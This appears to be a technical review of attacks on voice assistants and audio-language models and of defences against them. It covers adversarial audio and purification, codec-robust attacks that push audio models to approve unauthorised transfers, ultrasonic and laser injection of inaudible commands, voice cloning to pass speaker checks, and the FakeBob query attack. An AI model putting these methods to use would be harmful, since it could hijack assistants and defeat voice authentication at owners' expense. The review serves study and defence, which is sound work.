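Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on recordings of single spoken digits. It lowered accuracy on normal recordings from 100% to 97%. The protected system still recognised 84% of the digits under an adaptive attack that calculated gradients through the whole cleaning process, compared with 1% with no defence and at most 1% with smoothing, resampling or filtering. Averaging the attack over the random noise made little difference.

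The attacker had to keep the perturbation below 0.002 of full scale, or about 66 units. Hussain's team needed more than that on average to fool an undefended DeepSpeech. When Wu and colleagues allowed a perturbation eight times as large, a shorter attack of ten optimisation steps cut accuracy to 53%. Adding more noise before the cleaning raised accuracy to 69%, but too much noise destroys the digit along with the perturbation. With ten steps of noise, accuracy was only 67% even against the quietest attack.

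The best amount of noise therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, which a defender doesn't know in advance. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes sample-specific noise injection, which estimates a suitable amount for each recording. An assistant also has to understand whole sentences, and WavePurifier extends the approach to longer speech by cleaning it in a hierarchy of stages, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes simpler methods such as filtering, compression and smoothing as "easy to use, but not effective".

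AudioPure arguably has the best result of any defence here against quiet adaptive attacks, with a small loss of accuracy. But that result comes from its own designers' test, as do the results for WaveGuard, Dompteur and the smoothing method. The temporal-dependency test also withstood its designers' attacks, but other researchers later broke it.

### Training on adversarial examples

A developer can also change the recogniser instead of the audio. In adversarial training, a program alters recordings to fool the model throughout its training, and the model learns to recognise these correctly too.

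In the same digit experiment, accuracy on normal recordings stayed at 100% with adversarial training. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 71% when the perturbation's peak was limited, as in the training attacks, and to 65% when its total energy was limited instead. The protection therefore carried over only partly to a kind of attack the model hadn't been trained on. Against a black-box attack that queries the system repeatedly, accuracy was 92% with adversarial training and 86% with AudioPure.

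Full speech recognition is harder to protect in this way because training must continually generate new attacks, and a strong attack on a sentence can take thousands of optimisation steps. Olivier and Raj report that earlier work on speech recognisers had used a simpler attack in training, which gives much weaker protection. The digit results come from a system that chooses between ten words, so they are weak evidence of how an assistant with an open vocabulary would perform.

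### Attacks that survive compression

Compression seemed a promising defence for audio-language models because much audio is compressed anyway. Internet phone calls, voice messages and uploaded songs all go through a codec, a program that compresses sound and restores it. Sadasivan and colleagues found that their attack almost always failed after compression with EnCodec, a neural-network codec.

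*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) uses a codec, EnCodec, to build the attack. EnCodec first converts a recording into a compact set of numbers that describe what it should preserve. The paper's program, CodecAttack, perturbs these numbers instead of the waveform, then converts them back into sound. The perturbation therefore consists of the kind of detail that a codec keeps. In much of the optimisation, CodecAttack also compresses the result with Opus at a randomly chosen quality. As in the attack on rounding, it ignores the compression when it calculates how to change the sound.

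Roh and colleagues used CodecAttack to try to make three models, for example, confirm an unauthorised transfer as a bank's voice agent or give a favourable verdict as a job-interview system. After Opus compression at moderate quality, CodecAttack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. An attack that altered the waveform directly, with the same training against Opus, never succeeded more than 26% of the time. CodecAttack also succeeded up to 100% of the time after MP3 compression and up to 84% after AAC, although it had not been trained on either format.

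About 88% of the perturbation's energy was below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their data because that range is important for speech. A codec that removed the sound in this range would also damage the speech. Mel inversion and linear predictive coding, the strongest of WaveGuard's alterations, also preserve a compact description of speech, so an attack that works directly on that description might make them less effective too.

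CodecAttack requires full access to the target model, and Roh and colleagues delivered the sound digitally, without a loudspeaker or microphone. The immediate risk is to services that accept calls or uploaded recordings.

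## Commands sent by ultrasound or laser, and ways to block them

Filtering and compression act on a recording that the device has already made. An attacker can instead use ultrasound or laser light to exploit the microphone, so that the recording contains a voice command that nobody in the room said or heard.

### How ultrasound becomes a voice command

An ideal microphone circuit would multiply the incoming signal $s$ by a constant. A real one also distorts it slightly, and Zhang and colleagues model the distortion as a squared term:

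$$\text{output} = k_1 s + k_2 s^2$$

The attacker takes a recorded command $m(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, with frequency $f$:

$$s(t) = \bigl(1+m(t)\bigr)\cos(2\pi f t)$$

AM radio carries voices in the same way. All the energy in $s$ lies near $f$, where people can't hear it. If the circuit only multiplied the signal, the low-pass filter would remove it and nothing would be left. But the circuit also squares it, and since $\cos^2 x = (1+\cos 2x)/2$, the squared term is

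$$k_2 s^2 = \frac{k_2}{2}\,\bigl(1 + 2m + m^2\bigr)\,\bigl(1+\cos(4\pi f t)\bigr)$$

The filter removes everything near $f$ and $2f$, which leaves

$$\frac{k_2}{2} + k_2\,m(t) + \frac{k_2}{2}\,m(t)^2$$

The first term is constant and makes no sound. The second is the attacker's command, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The third is a distorted by-product that some defences are designed to detect.

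If the carrier is at 25 kHz and the command is a single 1 kHz tone, the transmitted signal has three components, at 24, 25 and 26 kHz. Squaring the signal multiplies these components together, which creates tones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. The filter removes the sums, which lie between 48 and 52 kHz. Neighbouring components differ by 1 kHz, which recovers the original tone, and the outer two differ by 2 kHz, which produces the residue. If the tone varies the carrier's strength all the way down to zero, the residue is a quarter as strong as the recovered tone.

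A digital filter cannot remove the false 1 kHz tone without also removing any 1 kHz sound in the owner's voice, because the two are already mixed when the converter measures the voltage. Software could estimate the false tone and subtract it if it also had a recording of the ultrasound, but the low-pass filter removes the ultrasound after the distortion has occurred and before the signal reaches the converter.

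The recovered speech is more distorted than speech from an ordinary loudspeaker. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the spectrum of the word "Hey" differed from the original recording after each kind of playback. Ordinary playback scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic version 7.6. Recognisers can usually process speech that scores below 8.

### Extending the range

In the 2017 DolphinAttack, Zhang and colleagues used an ultrasonic loudspeaker to send commands to 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. The attack worked on nearly all of them. Its maximum range varied from 2 cm to 175 cm and differed even between devices with the same assistant, because it depended heavily on the microphone and its circuits. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in simulated office noise, but only 30% of the time in street noise. The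 team also built a portable transmitter from a phone and less than $3 worth of parts, which reached 27 cm.

Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, developed a similar attack in parallel at Princeton.

Raising the power extends the range only up to a point, because loudspeakers also distort sound. At high power, the loudspeaker itself turns part of the ultrasound into an audible command. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) found in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that earlier attacks stayed inaudible only within five feet of an Amazon Echo.

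They solved this problem by dividing the command's spectrum among an array of 61 loudspeakers. Distortion in a loudspeaker produces tones at the differences between the frequencies it plays. If each loudspeaker plays only a narrow slice of the spectrum, those tones are too low for people to hear. The microphone picks up all the slices, and the squared term in its response recreates the command. However, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) warns that uncoordinated ultrasonic sources can create audible by-products, which may reveal an attack.

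SurfingAttack, published in 2020, sends the ultrasound through a table. The attacker hides a small transmitter, for example under the table, and its vibrations travel through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. Objects on the table can block an attack through the air but have little effect on this one.

A solid surface distorts the signal in a different way, because high frequencies travel through it faster than low ones. *SUAD* approximates the speed in a tabletop as proportional to the square root of frequency, so a 26 kHz component travels about 4% faster than one at 24 kHz. The components of the command therefore arrive at different times, and the gap between them grows with distance.

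The 2025 SUAD attack corrects for this. Six microphones locate the phone from the sound it makes when the owner puts it down. A neural network then generates the command in a copy of the owner's voice, with the opposite distortion built in. On six phones, the wake phrase worked at a median rate of at least 89.8%, compared with at most 74% for SurfingAttack. But the training data included the table materials used in the tests, so the system might do worse on an unfamiliar table.

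NUIT, from 2023, removed the need for special hardware by using near-ultrasound, at the top of the range ordinary loudspeakers can play. The attacker may not have to be in the building, because a video or call could play the command through the victim's own loudspeaker.

The table shows how far these attacks reached. The tests used different devices, rooms and measures of success, so the distances can't be used to rank the attacks. The success rates for NUIT and the loudspeaker array, and the figures for a 2019 follow-up to DolphinAttack, come from *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025).

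| Attack | Route | Distance | Result at that distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DolphinAttack, 2017 | Air | 1.75 m | Greatest distance for any device |
| Song and Mittal, 2017 | Air | 3 m | 100% on an Android phone |
| Loudspeaker array, 2018 | Air | 7.6 m | 50% |
| DolphinAttack follow-up, 2019 | Air | 19.8 m | 100% |
| SurfingAttack, 2020 | Table | 0.45–1.10 m | 50%, in tests by the SUAD team |
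| NUIT, 2023 | Air | 3.8 m | Over 80% |
| SUAD, 2025 | Table | 1.13–1.58 m | 50% |

Ultrasound can also alter a command as the user speaks it. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* presents VRIFLE, which sends a perturbation by ultrasound while the user talks, to change what the recogniser transcribes. Because people can't hear ultrasound, the attacker doesn't have to hide the perturbation under music or keep it faint.

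### Sending longer messages

A short command can survive some distortion, especially if the recogniser needs only a word or two of it, but a long set of instructions for an assistant built on a language model has to arrive nearly intact. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the distortion and corrected for it in advance.

They played a series of near-ultrasonic test tones through ordinary loudspeakers and recorded which audible frequencies came out, and how strongly. The results form a matrix $M$ that predicts the microphone's output from the signal sent. To deliver speech with spectrum $W$, their program finds the signal $X$ that minimises

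$$\|MX - W\|^2 + \lambda\|X\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted output is from the intended speech. The second stops the program from boosting frequencies that hardly get through. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program multiplies a frequency that arrives at half strength by 1.9, close to the 2 needed for exact correction. At a frequency that arrives at a thousandth of its strength, exact correction would multiply it by 1,000, which would mostly amplify errors. The program instead multiplies it by about 0.1, which in effect leaves it out.

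The attacker doesn't have to measure the victim's device or room, because $M$ is an average over several devices and rooms. Transcripts of the messages had only 2 to 4% of their words wrong with office, street, park or restaurant noise in the background. The assistant complied with the messages almost as often at four metres, the greatest distance Ling and colleagues tried, as at one metre.

In these tests, a phone or microphone recorded the sound and a cloud service transcribed it. The tests show that long messages can get through the air and the microphone, but not that such messages can wake a locked phone or a smart speaker.

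The researchers tested whether people could hear the signal by giving 32 participants an ABX test about a metre from the loudspeaker, using background audio with and without a hidden message. Across five kinds of background, participants were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also rated the two versions as almost indistinguishable.

This is good evidence that most adults would not notice the signal at that volume. But some people can hear the lower part of its 17 to 22 kHz range. Zhang and colleagues avoided 18 to 20 kHz because children can still hear those frequencies, and the 2026 test included nobody under 21. One participant with unusually good hearing would also barely raise the average. If one of the 32 had heard the signal every time and the rest had guessed, the expected average would be 51.6%.

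### Commands sent by laser

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) discovered that microphones in speech assistants also respond to light. They varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the small hole where sound enters the microphone. The microphone produced the same kind of electrical signal as it would for speech.

To find out why, the team opened a microphone and aimed a fine laser spot at different parts. The signal was strongest when the laser hit the chip that converts the membrane's movement into a voltage. Light creates a small current in the chip, which the rest of the circuit processes as sound. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this, but the microphone still responded when the laser hit the membrane. Sugawara and colleagues think the changing light makes the membrane vibrate, an effect that Alexander Graham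 Bell discovered in other materials in 1880.

*Light Commands* tested laser attacks on 17 devices and counted a distance as successful only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row. A 5-milliwatt laser, no stronger than a legal laser pointer in the United States, controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. A 60-milliwatt laser controlled most of the smart speakers from 50 metres, the limit of that test. The same laser had to be closer to control phones, within 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for two Android phones.

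Success can fall off sharply with distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres and none at 27.

The researchers also aimed the 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill in another building, 75 metres away. The command worked through a closed double-glazed window, although wind made the beam wobble.

A laser attack needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so moving a smart speaker away from the window may be enough to prevent it. The owner might also see the spot of light, or notice the device light up and answer. An attacker can make the answer harder to hear by first telling the assistant to lower its volume, and can avoid a visible spot by using an infrared laser. The infrared laser worked in tests, but for safety reasons researchers tried it from only 30 cm.

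### Looking for traces in the recording

Ultrasonic commands leave a residue, $m(t)^2$, that ordinary speech lacks. If a voice contains tones at 200 and 230 Hz, squaring the signal adds a tone at their difference, 30 Hz, and voices normally contain little sound that low. The residue is also never negative, so it pushes the waveform to one side.

Roy and colleagues built LipRead, a software detector that looks for such traces. An attacker can remove some of them. In the example with the 25 kHz carrier, leaving out the 24 kHz component removes the 2 kHz residue. But the low-frequency differences between the tones of a voice remain, so they are a more reliable clue.

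LipRead's main weakness is that its measures vary between microphones. Ning and colleagues recorded the same command on several devices and calculated three of these measures. One of them, how lopsided the waveform was, differed by 81% between devices. LipRead also classified recordings of the attack from three recent phones as genuine speech. Ning's team was arguing for a rival defence, and a manufacturer could calibrate the detector for its own microphones, but the test shows that one set of thresholds will not suit every device.

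Sirens' Whisper corrects the signal in advance to make the microphone's output match clean speech. This may also weaken the residue, but Ling and colleagues did not test their signal against LipRead.

Researchers have also examined a detector that compares the audible part of a recording with the near-ultrasonic part. In an attack, the command controls the strength of the ultrasound, which therefore rises and falls with the waveform of the recovered speech. There should be no such match when the owner speaks.

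This detector needs a recording that still contains the ultrasound. When the team played its signal to three devices, a Redmi Note 12 phone preserved the near-ultrasonic part, but low-pass filters in an iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision microphone removed it. The distortion had already produced the command before this filtering, so the attack still worked on these two devices, slightly better than on the Redmi.

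Recordings at the usual sampling rates can't represent a 25 kHz carrier. A manufacturer would have to add a separate path that preserves the ultrasound for the detector to use this method against all ultrasonic attacks.

Another approach is to train a classifier on the differences without specifying them in advance. Zhang and colleagues built one in 2017 that correctly identified seven attacks and seven genuine recordings, but that test is too small to establish a reliable detection rate.

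A laser attack may leave even less evidence than an ultrasound attack. In tests by Sugawara and colleagues, the microphone's output increased in proportion to the changes in the light, so a detector that looks for the squared residue would probably miss the attack.

### Comparing several microphones

Most smart speakers have several microphones, and a voice from across the room reaches all of them at similar strength. A 1 kHz sound wave is about 34 cm long and bends easily around the speaker, but a 25 kHz ultrasound wave is only 1.4 cm long, so the speaker blocks much of it from the microphones on the far side. Since the strength of the recovered command depends on the square of the ultrasound's strength, halving the ultrasound at one microphone cuts the command there to a quarter.

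EarArray, published in 2021, detects ultrasonic commands using differences between microphones. These differences remain after each microphone's filter has removed the ultrasound, an advantage over the correlation detector.

The same idea should work against a laser aimed at a single microphone. All the devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested had more than one microphone, yet they accepted commands that reached only one. Requiring the microphones to pick up similar signals would have stopped those attacks. An attacker could respond with a beam wide enough to cover several microphones. The team experimented with a wider beam to make aiming easier, but it requires a more powerful laser.

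The software needs a separate signal from each microphone. The device's manufacturer has access to these signals, but Ning and colleagues point out that many commercial smart speakers do not share their audio with outside developers. Outside researchers therefore can't install or test such a defence on those products.

### Cancelling or jamming the command

A defender can also try to stop the command from forming properly. Zhang and colleagues proposed a circuit placed before the low-pass filter. The circuit would detect ultrasound that carries a voice, work out the command and subtract it from the microphone's signal, leaving the owner's speech intact. Existing devices do not have this circuit.

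In 2019 Yitao He and colleagues proposed adding loudspeakers that interfere with inaudible commands. According to Ning and colleagues, the method stopped more than 90% of attacks but needed a loudspeaker array too bulky for a portable device.

The defence in *SUAD* continuously plays a faint jamming signal at about 18 kHz, using only the phone's own loudspeaker. When an ultrasonic attack arrives, the squared term in the microphone's response mixes the jamming signal with the attacker's carrier, and their product falls in the audible band on top of the command. Without an attack there is no carrier to mix with, so ordinary speech is almost unaffected.

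The attacker chooses the frequency and timing of the attack, so the team trained one jamming signal to work across many combinations of the two. The signal had a success rate of more than 98% in tests with the attacker's transmitter 50 cm away.

Tests at different frequencies and start times make this result more convincing, but the researchers did not design an attack to overcome the jamming. A louder attack might succeed. If the attack's amplitude is $g$ and the jamming signal's is $j$, the recovered command grows with $g^2$ and the interference with $gj$. Doubling $g$ therefore makes the command four times as strong but the interference only twice as strong. The jamming signal also repeats, so an attacker could record it and try to compensate for it.

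The jamming signal may also bother people or animals. It plays continuously at a frequency that Zhang and colleagues avoided because children can hear it. Dogs and cats can hear frequencies well above it.

### Keeping ultrasound and light out of the microphone

A barrier in front of the microphone can act before the distortion occurs. Ning and colleagues designed MetaGuardian, a small 3D-printed resin attachment that fits over a phone's or speaker's microphone. It contains tiny cavities that absorb sound near their resonant frequency,

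$$f_0 = \frac{v}{4(h+r)}$$

where $v$ is the speed of sound, $h$ is the depth of the cavity and $r$ is the radius of its neck. If $h$ and $r$ add up to 3.4 mm, the cavity absorbs sound at about 25 kHz.

One cavity covers a range of only 1 or 2 kHz, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13 of them. The researchers needed only three because they placed them a tenth of a millimetre apart, so that each affected its neighbours and widened the range they absorbed. The attachment also has a coiled channel that amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, which is meant to disrupt adversarial examples hidden in audible sound.

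On nine phones and smart speakers, MetaGuardian stopped every DolphinAttack, loudspeaker-array and NUIT command at each attack's longest known range. It still stopped more than 93% when the researchers moved the transmitter to half a metre away. The devices also recognised all the genuine commands in the test, which came from synthetic voices and 20 volunteers.

Ning and colleagues tested the laser defence less directly. They shone a laser pointer at the attachment and used a light sensor to confirm that no light got through, but did not try to send a command by laser. Opaque resin should block light well, so the openings that let in the owner's voice most need testing.

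Like Zhang's classifier and SUAD's jamming, MetaGuardian was tested against existing attacks that were not designed to defeat it. The researchers acknowledge that its fixed frequency bands would be ineffective against an attack that hops between frequencies. They also say that designs of this kind are often bulky and unattractive, and that blocking ultrasound may interfere with features such as gesture recognition.

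Manufacturers could instead build the protection into the microphone. Zhang and colleagues recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound, and their 2017 tests of the iPhone 6 Plus showed that this was possible. The phone recognised none of their inaudible control commands, and the wake phrase worked only from 2 cm away. The researchers also found distortion in the microphone's own output, so a filter between the microphone and the amplifier would be too late to prevent all of it.

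Near-ultrasound is harder to block. A microphone for recording music must capture sound up to about 20 kHz, which includes much of the band that Sirens' Whisper uses. A smart speaker used only for speech could block everything above 8 kHz before it reaches the microphone, but a phone that also records music could not.

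## Commands in a cloned or synthetic voice

Whether an attacker uses ultrasound, a laser or an ordinary loudspeaker, the command has to be in some voice. Any synthetic voice will do if the assistant accepts commands from anyone, but if it checks who is speaking, the attacker needs a copy of an enrolled user's voice or some other sound that passes the check. Clear synthetic speech doesn't rely on a fault in the microphone or the recogniser, because the assistant transcribes it correctly.

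### What assistants check about the speaker

On Amazon's and Google's smart speakers, the voice check mainly controls access to personal information. Many other commands work in any voice.

Amazon's voice check, called voice ID, lets Alexa recognise users, address them by name and personalise its answers, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal messages, calendars and reminders among the features that use it. Buying by voice is on by default, but the owner can turn it off, require a spoken code or choose the "Only recognized voices" setting. That setting does not apply to digital purchases such as Kindle books and Alexa skills (apps that run on Alexa), according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Amazon also warns that anyone who uses the device may be able to access notes the owner has asked Alexa+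 to remember.

Google's equivalent is Voice Match. When it is on, the speaker withholds results from Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Photos if it doesn't recognise the voice, according to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*. If the household turns Voice Match off and then turns these personal results back on, anyone can get them. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* says guests can play music through the default service of the first person who set up Voice Match. On Android phones, "Hey Google" doesn't work without Voice Match.

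Android Authority reported that Google had removed a feature that let people unlock their Android phones by voice. Google had warned users that a similar voice or a recording might also unlock the phone. Gizmodo found much the same warning on a feature that let people confirm purchases by voice.

Siri applies its check earlier, to "Hey Siri" itself and, in the iOS 17 design, to the request as well. An attacker therefore needs an acceptable voice even for a harmless command. (Wang and colleagues included cloned voices in their 2023 retest, on Siri and Bixby among others.)

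### A smart speaker that obeys itself

If an assistant accepts commands from any voice, the attacker may not need a separate loudspeaker. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, made an Amazon Echo carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. The attacker first has to get the Echo to play a recording, either by connecting a phone to it over Bluetooth or by tricking the owner into opening a malicious radio skill. The recording contains the wake word and a command. The Echo's microphone picks these up, and Alexa responds as if someone in the room had spoken.

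The researchers used stock voices from Google's text-to-speech service, which did not imitate the owner. On a third-generation Echo Dot, requests for the time in the best of these voices almost always worked. Longer commands often failed because an Echo lowers its own volume when it hears the wake word, which made the rest of the command it was playing too quiet. The researchers found a bug that kept the volume up. Using it, they switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, dialled a full phone number in 11 of 15 and changed a calendar in eight of nine. All five attempts to buy something worked, although one bought the wrong product. When Alexa asked for confirmation, the recording played a "yes" a few seconds later.

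The 99% success rate that the paper highlights applies to an Echo with several objects close by, which reflect the sound back to the microphone. The average in other positions was above 50%.

Some of the synthetic voices stopped working when the researchers repeated them too often in a short time. The researchers suspected a defence against replayed recordings, and got around it by changing the pitch slightly after each attempt. Burger King had similarly got around Google's block on its advertisement by recording new versions.

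Esposito and colleagues also tested the attack in three homes, using their own Echo. They needed about 25 seconds alone in the room to connect a phone, and could later reconnect and issue commands from outside the building. Everyone in the same room as the Echo heard the commands. Among people in rooms that weren't next door, only one noticed anything, and that person thought Alexa had said something. The attacker therefore has to wait until people are out, asleep or at the other end of the house. Adversarial examples could in principle disguise the commands, but they seldom worked when the Echo played them to itself.

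Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity. A defence against this attack has an unusual advantage, because the device already has a copy of the sound it is playing. The researchers suggest that the device check that copy for the wake word and, if it finds it, ignore any match from the microphone. This would not stop the same synthetic voice played from a television or a laptop.

### Three ways to copy a voice

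An attacker who has to pass a voice check can build the command from pieces of the target's recorded speech. In concatenative synthesis, a program lines up a recording with its transcript to find where each speech sound begins and ends. It then cuts the recording into diphones, which run from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next. Each diphone preserves the natural transition between two sounds, and the joins are less noticeable because sounds are usually steadiest in the middle.

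The word "lock" has three sounds and needs four diphones, counting the silence before and after it. If the target has never said "lock", the program can take the first diphone from "later", the second from "lot", the third from "rock" and the last from "back". It reuses whole words when the target has said them. The result can sound choppy, but it is made from recordings of the target's real voice.

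Text-to-speech cloning generates new sound instead. Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, used a system called SV2TTS, which has three neural networks:

1. A speaker encoder turns a recording of the target into a list of numbers that describes the voice.
2. A synthesis network takes this list and the text of the command, and predicts how strong each frequency band should be from moment to moment.
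3. A vocoder turns that prediction into a waveform, supplying the fine detail that the bands leave out.

The first network does the same job as the one Apple uses to compare voices. A cloning system and a speaker-verification system may therefore represent a voice in very similar ways, which would help a clone pass verification.

In voice conversion, the attacker speaks the command instead of supplying it as text, and the program changes the voice to the target's. AutoVC, the second system in the study, passes the speech through a bottleneck made narrow enough to keep the words but lose the characteristics of the attacker's voice. A decoder then rebuilds the speech using a description of the target's voice.

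These methods need very different amounts of recorded speech. Concatenation depends on which sounds appear in the target's recordings. In a collection of audiobooks, talks and interviews, it took two to four minutes of speech to supply half the diphones needed for nine test commands, and up to five minutes to supply 80%. SV2TTS can work from five seconds, because its networks have learned from many other speakers how voices vary. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, more speech helped, but the benefit levelled off before ten sentences.

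### Spliced commands and Alexa's voice ID

*Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) tested whether commands made by concatenation, or joining pieces of recorded speech, were good enough to fool Alexa. In the attack it considered, malware on a computer near a smart speaker could record the owner, assemble a command and play it. The concatenation program and its data took up 34 megabytes, compared with 158 for a neural text-to-speech system, and used much less memory, so the malware would be easier to hide.

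The test covered 20 speakers and nine commands, from "what is my name?" to a request to unlock a car. When all the necessary diphones were available, Alexa understood 169 of the 180 commands, or about 94%. It often understood a command even when it misheard a word. It most often failed on the command to add bananas to a shopping cart.

Alexa also sends skills a score of 0, 100, 200 or 300 for how well the speaker matches an enrolled user. The developer of a banking skill, for example, could accept only the highest score. In the paper's detailed results, the spliced commands scored 300 for 19 of the 20 users and 200 for the other, though its summary says 90% got the top score.

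To test how selective the score was, He and colleagues also played commands built from one person's speech to another person's profile, pairing people of the same gender. The score was 200 or 300 in 53 of 180 pairs. A skill that accepted 200 would therefore let in many strangers who had not tried to copy the owner.

The paper claims that half of the commands succeed with only 30 seconds of the target's speech, and 80% with four minutes. The team estimated the 30-second result rather than cutting commands from recordings of that length. They assumed that a short recording would supply the most common diphones, estimated how much speech that represented, and filled the gaps with another person's voice. As donors they chose the man and the woman whose speech had best matched other people's profiles. About half the commands passed with only a fifth of the diphones from the target, but the researchers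 note that the best donor often passed with none. An attacker could use such a donor too, so the danger is real, but much of the success at 30 seconds may have come from the donor's voice. This part of the test used only two of the nine commands.

The victims' profiles are a more serious limitation. To avoid handling real people's voice data, the team enrolled each user with synthetic speech from a model trained on recordings of the same 20 speakers. The team also spliced the attack commands from those recordings, so the commands may have matched the profiles more closely than they would match a profile created by someone talking to an Echo at home. The commands also reached Alexa as digital audio, without passing through a loudspeaker or a room. The high scores are good evidence that Alexa accepts crudely spliced commands, but the success rate against real users could be quite different.

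### Cloned voices against real users

Wenger and colleagues had tested Alexa with real users and loudspeakers three years earlier. Fourteen volunteers set up voice profiles in the Alexa phone app and recorded 20 sentences each. The team used SV2TTS to synthesise seven commands in each person's voice, and the volunteers played them from a loudspeaker about 15 centimetres from the phone. On average, 62.2% of the commands got the same response as the real voice. At least two commands worked for every volunteer, and some gave access to email or calendars.

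In a few extra tests, however, another person's ordinary voice also accessed supposedly protected information, so some of the successful commands may not have needed a clone. The clearest test of speaker recognition was probably "Alexa say who is talking with you now", which worked for five of the 14 volunteers (35.7%).

The same volunteers tried to log in to WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app that recognises users by the way they read out a fixed number. Nine of the 14 got in with at least one synthetic recording, but for most of them only one or two of their six recordings worked reliably. WeChat allowed six voice attempts a day.

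Two other systems accepted audio files, so the team could test them on a larger scale. The systems were Resemblyzer, an open speaker-recognition program, and Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud service. The table shows how often each accepted cloned voices of speakers from two public collections of recordings.

| System and speakers | Text-to-speech (SV2TTS) | Voice conversion (AutoVC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
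| Resemblyzer, VCTK | 50.5% | 8.0% |
| Resemblyzer, LibriSpeech | 100% | 0% |
| Azure, VCTK | 29.5% | 14.5% |
| Azure, LibriSpeech | 21.5% | 0% |

The perfect score is probably due to Resemblyzer and the speaker encoder in SV2TTS having been trained towards the same objective. Azure rejected most individual attempts, but it accepted at least one of ten phrases for 62.5% of the speakers. A limit on the number of attempts therefore matters as much as the acceptance rate.

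Acceptance rates varied widely between speakers. Among VCTK speakers, Azure accepted 47.3% of the clones of women and 7.8% of the clones of men. In a third collection, clones of native English speakers passed 15% of the time and those of non-native speakers 7.5%. Clones made from noisy recordings never passed either system, even when the noise was quieter than the voice, so a recording made across a noisy room might have been useless with the cloning tools of 2021.

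Cloning and verification systems both change, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current products. When Wenger and colleagues repeated a 2015 attack with an older synthesiser, it still fooled the older verification systems at least 90% of the time, but Azure accepted at most 11.1% of the samples and Resemblyzer accepted none. They expected their own figures to understate the threat because they had used only free tools trained on public recordings.

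### What people notice

A clone that passes the voice check may still have to fool people who know the owner. Wenger and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 200 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of an unfamiliar speaker, listeners answered that the speakers were different half of the time and that they were the same 17.3% of the time. Otherwise, they were unsure. When the voice was Donald Trump's or Michelle Obama's, they answered that the speakers were different 79.9% of the time. Listeners also became more suspicious when told that some of the speech might be fake.

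People were much easier to fool when they had no reason to compare voices. In a second study, 14 computer-science students joined a video call with the cameras off for an interview about speech recognition. One of the two interviewers spoke only through recordings of a cloned voice. All 14 students answered this interviewer's questions, opened a website on request and handed over their student ID number. The real interviewer had told ten of them that the colleague was ill, which explained the odd voice. The other four later said something had seemed off, but none of them had objected during the call.

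The setting helped the deception, since the request came from the students' own department and a real person was also on the call. In a family home, by contrast, people know the owner's voice well and will notice if it gives an order while the owner is out. But if nobody is there to hear the clone, it only has to fool the assistant.

### Passing as the owner without sounding like the owner

Speaker verification uses a model, so an attacker can also target it with adversarial examples. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents FakeBob, an attack that adds a perturbation to a recording of one person until the system accepts it as someone else. The aim is for people to still hear the first person.

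If $S(x)$ is the system's similarity score for a recording $x$ and $\theta$ is its threshold, FakeBob tries to reduce

$$f(x) = \max\{\theta - S(x),\,-\kappa\}$$

while keeping every sample of the perturbation below a fixed limit. With $\kappa = 0$, the program stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold. A larger $\kappa$ makes it continue until the score is well above it, which helps the recording to work on other systems.

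FakeBob sees the scores but not the calculations behind them, so it has to estimate which changes would raise the score. At each step it adds $m = 50$ patterns of faint random noise $u_j$ to the recording, one at a time, and asks the system to score each version:

$$\nabla f(x) \approx \frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x+\sigma u_j)\,u_j$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The patterns come in opposite pairs. If adding a pattern gives $f = 0.38$ and subtracting it gives 0.42, the pair contributes $(0.38-0.42)\,u = -0.04\,u$ to the sum. The program moves against the gradient, so it adds a little of that pattern to the recording.

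The program doesn't have access to the threshold either, so it estimates it. It sets a target slightly above the recording's current score, alters the recording until its score reaches the target, and repeats this with higher targets until the system accepts the recording. In one test, the estimate was 1.47 and the true threshold was 1.45.

FakeBob succeeded 99% of the time against two kinds of open verification system, using about 2,000 to 4,200 queries on average. It succeeded every time against Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service that revealed its scores. The researchers had set lenient thresholds on the open systems, which wrongly accepted about one ordinary impostor in ten, but stricter settings reportedly made little difference.

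Azure returned only its decisions, so Chen and colleagues built their recordings against an open system and relied on them also working on Azure. When Azure had to pick the speaker from five enrolled people, it identified 26% of the recordings as the intended person. The check on a single user saying a fixed phrase was much harder to fool. Azure rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. That is one success in 200 attempts, which Chen and colleagues report as a 10% success rate by counting only the ten recordings that weren't rejected as noisy.

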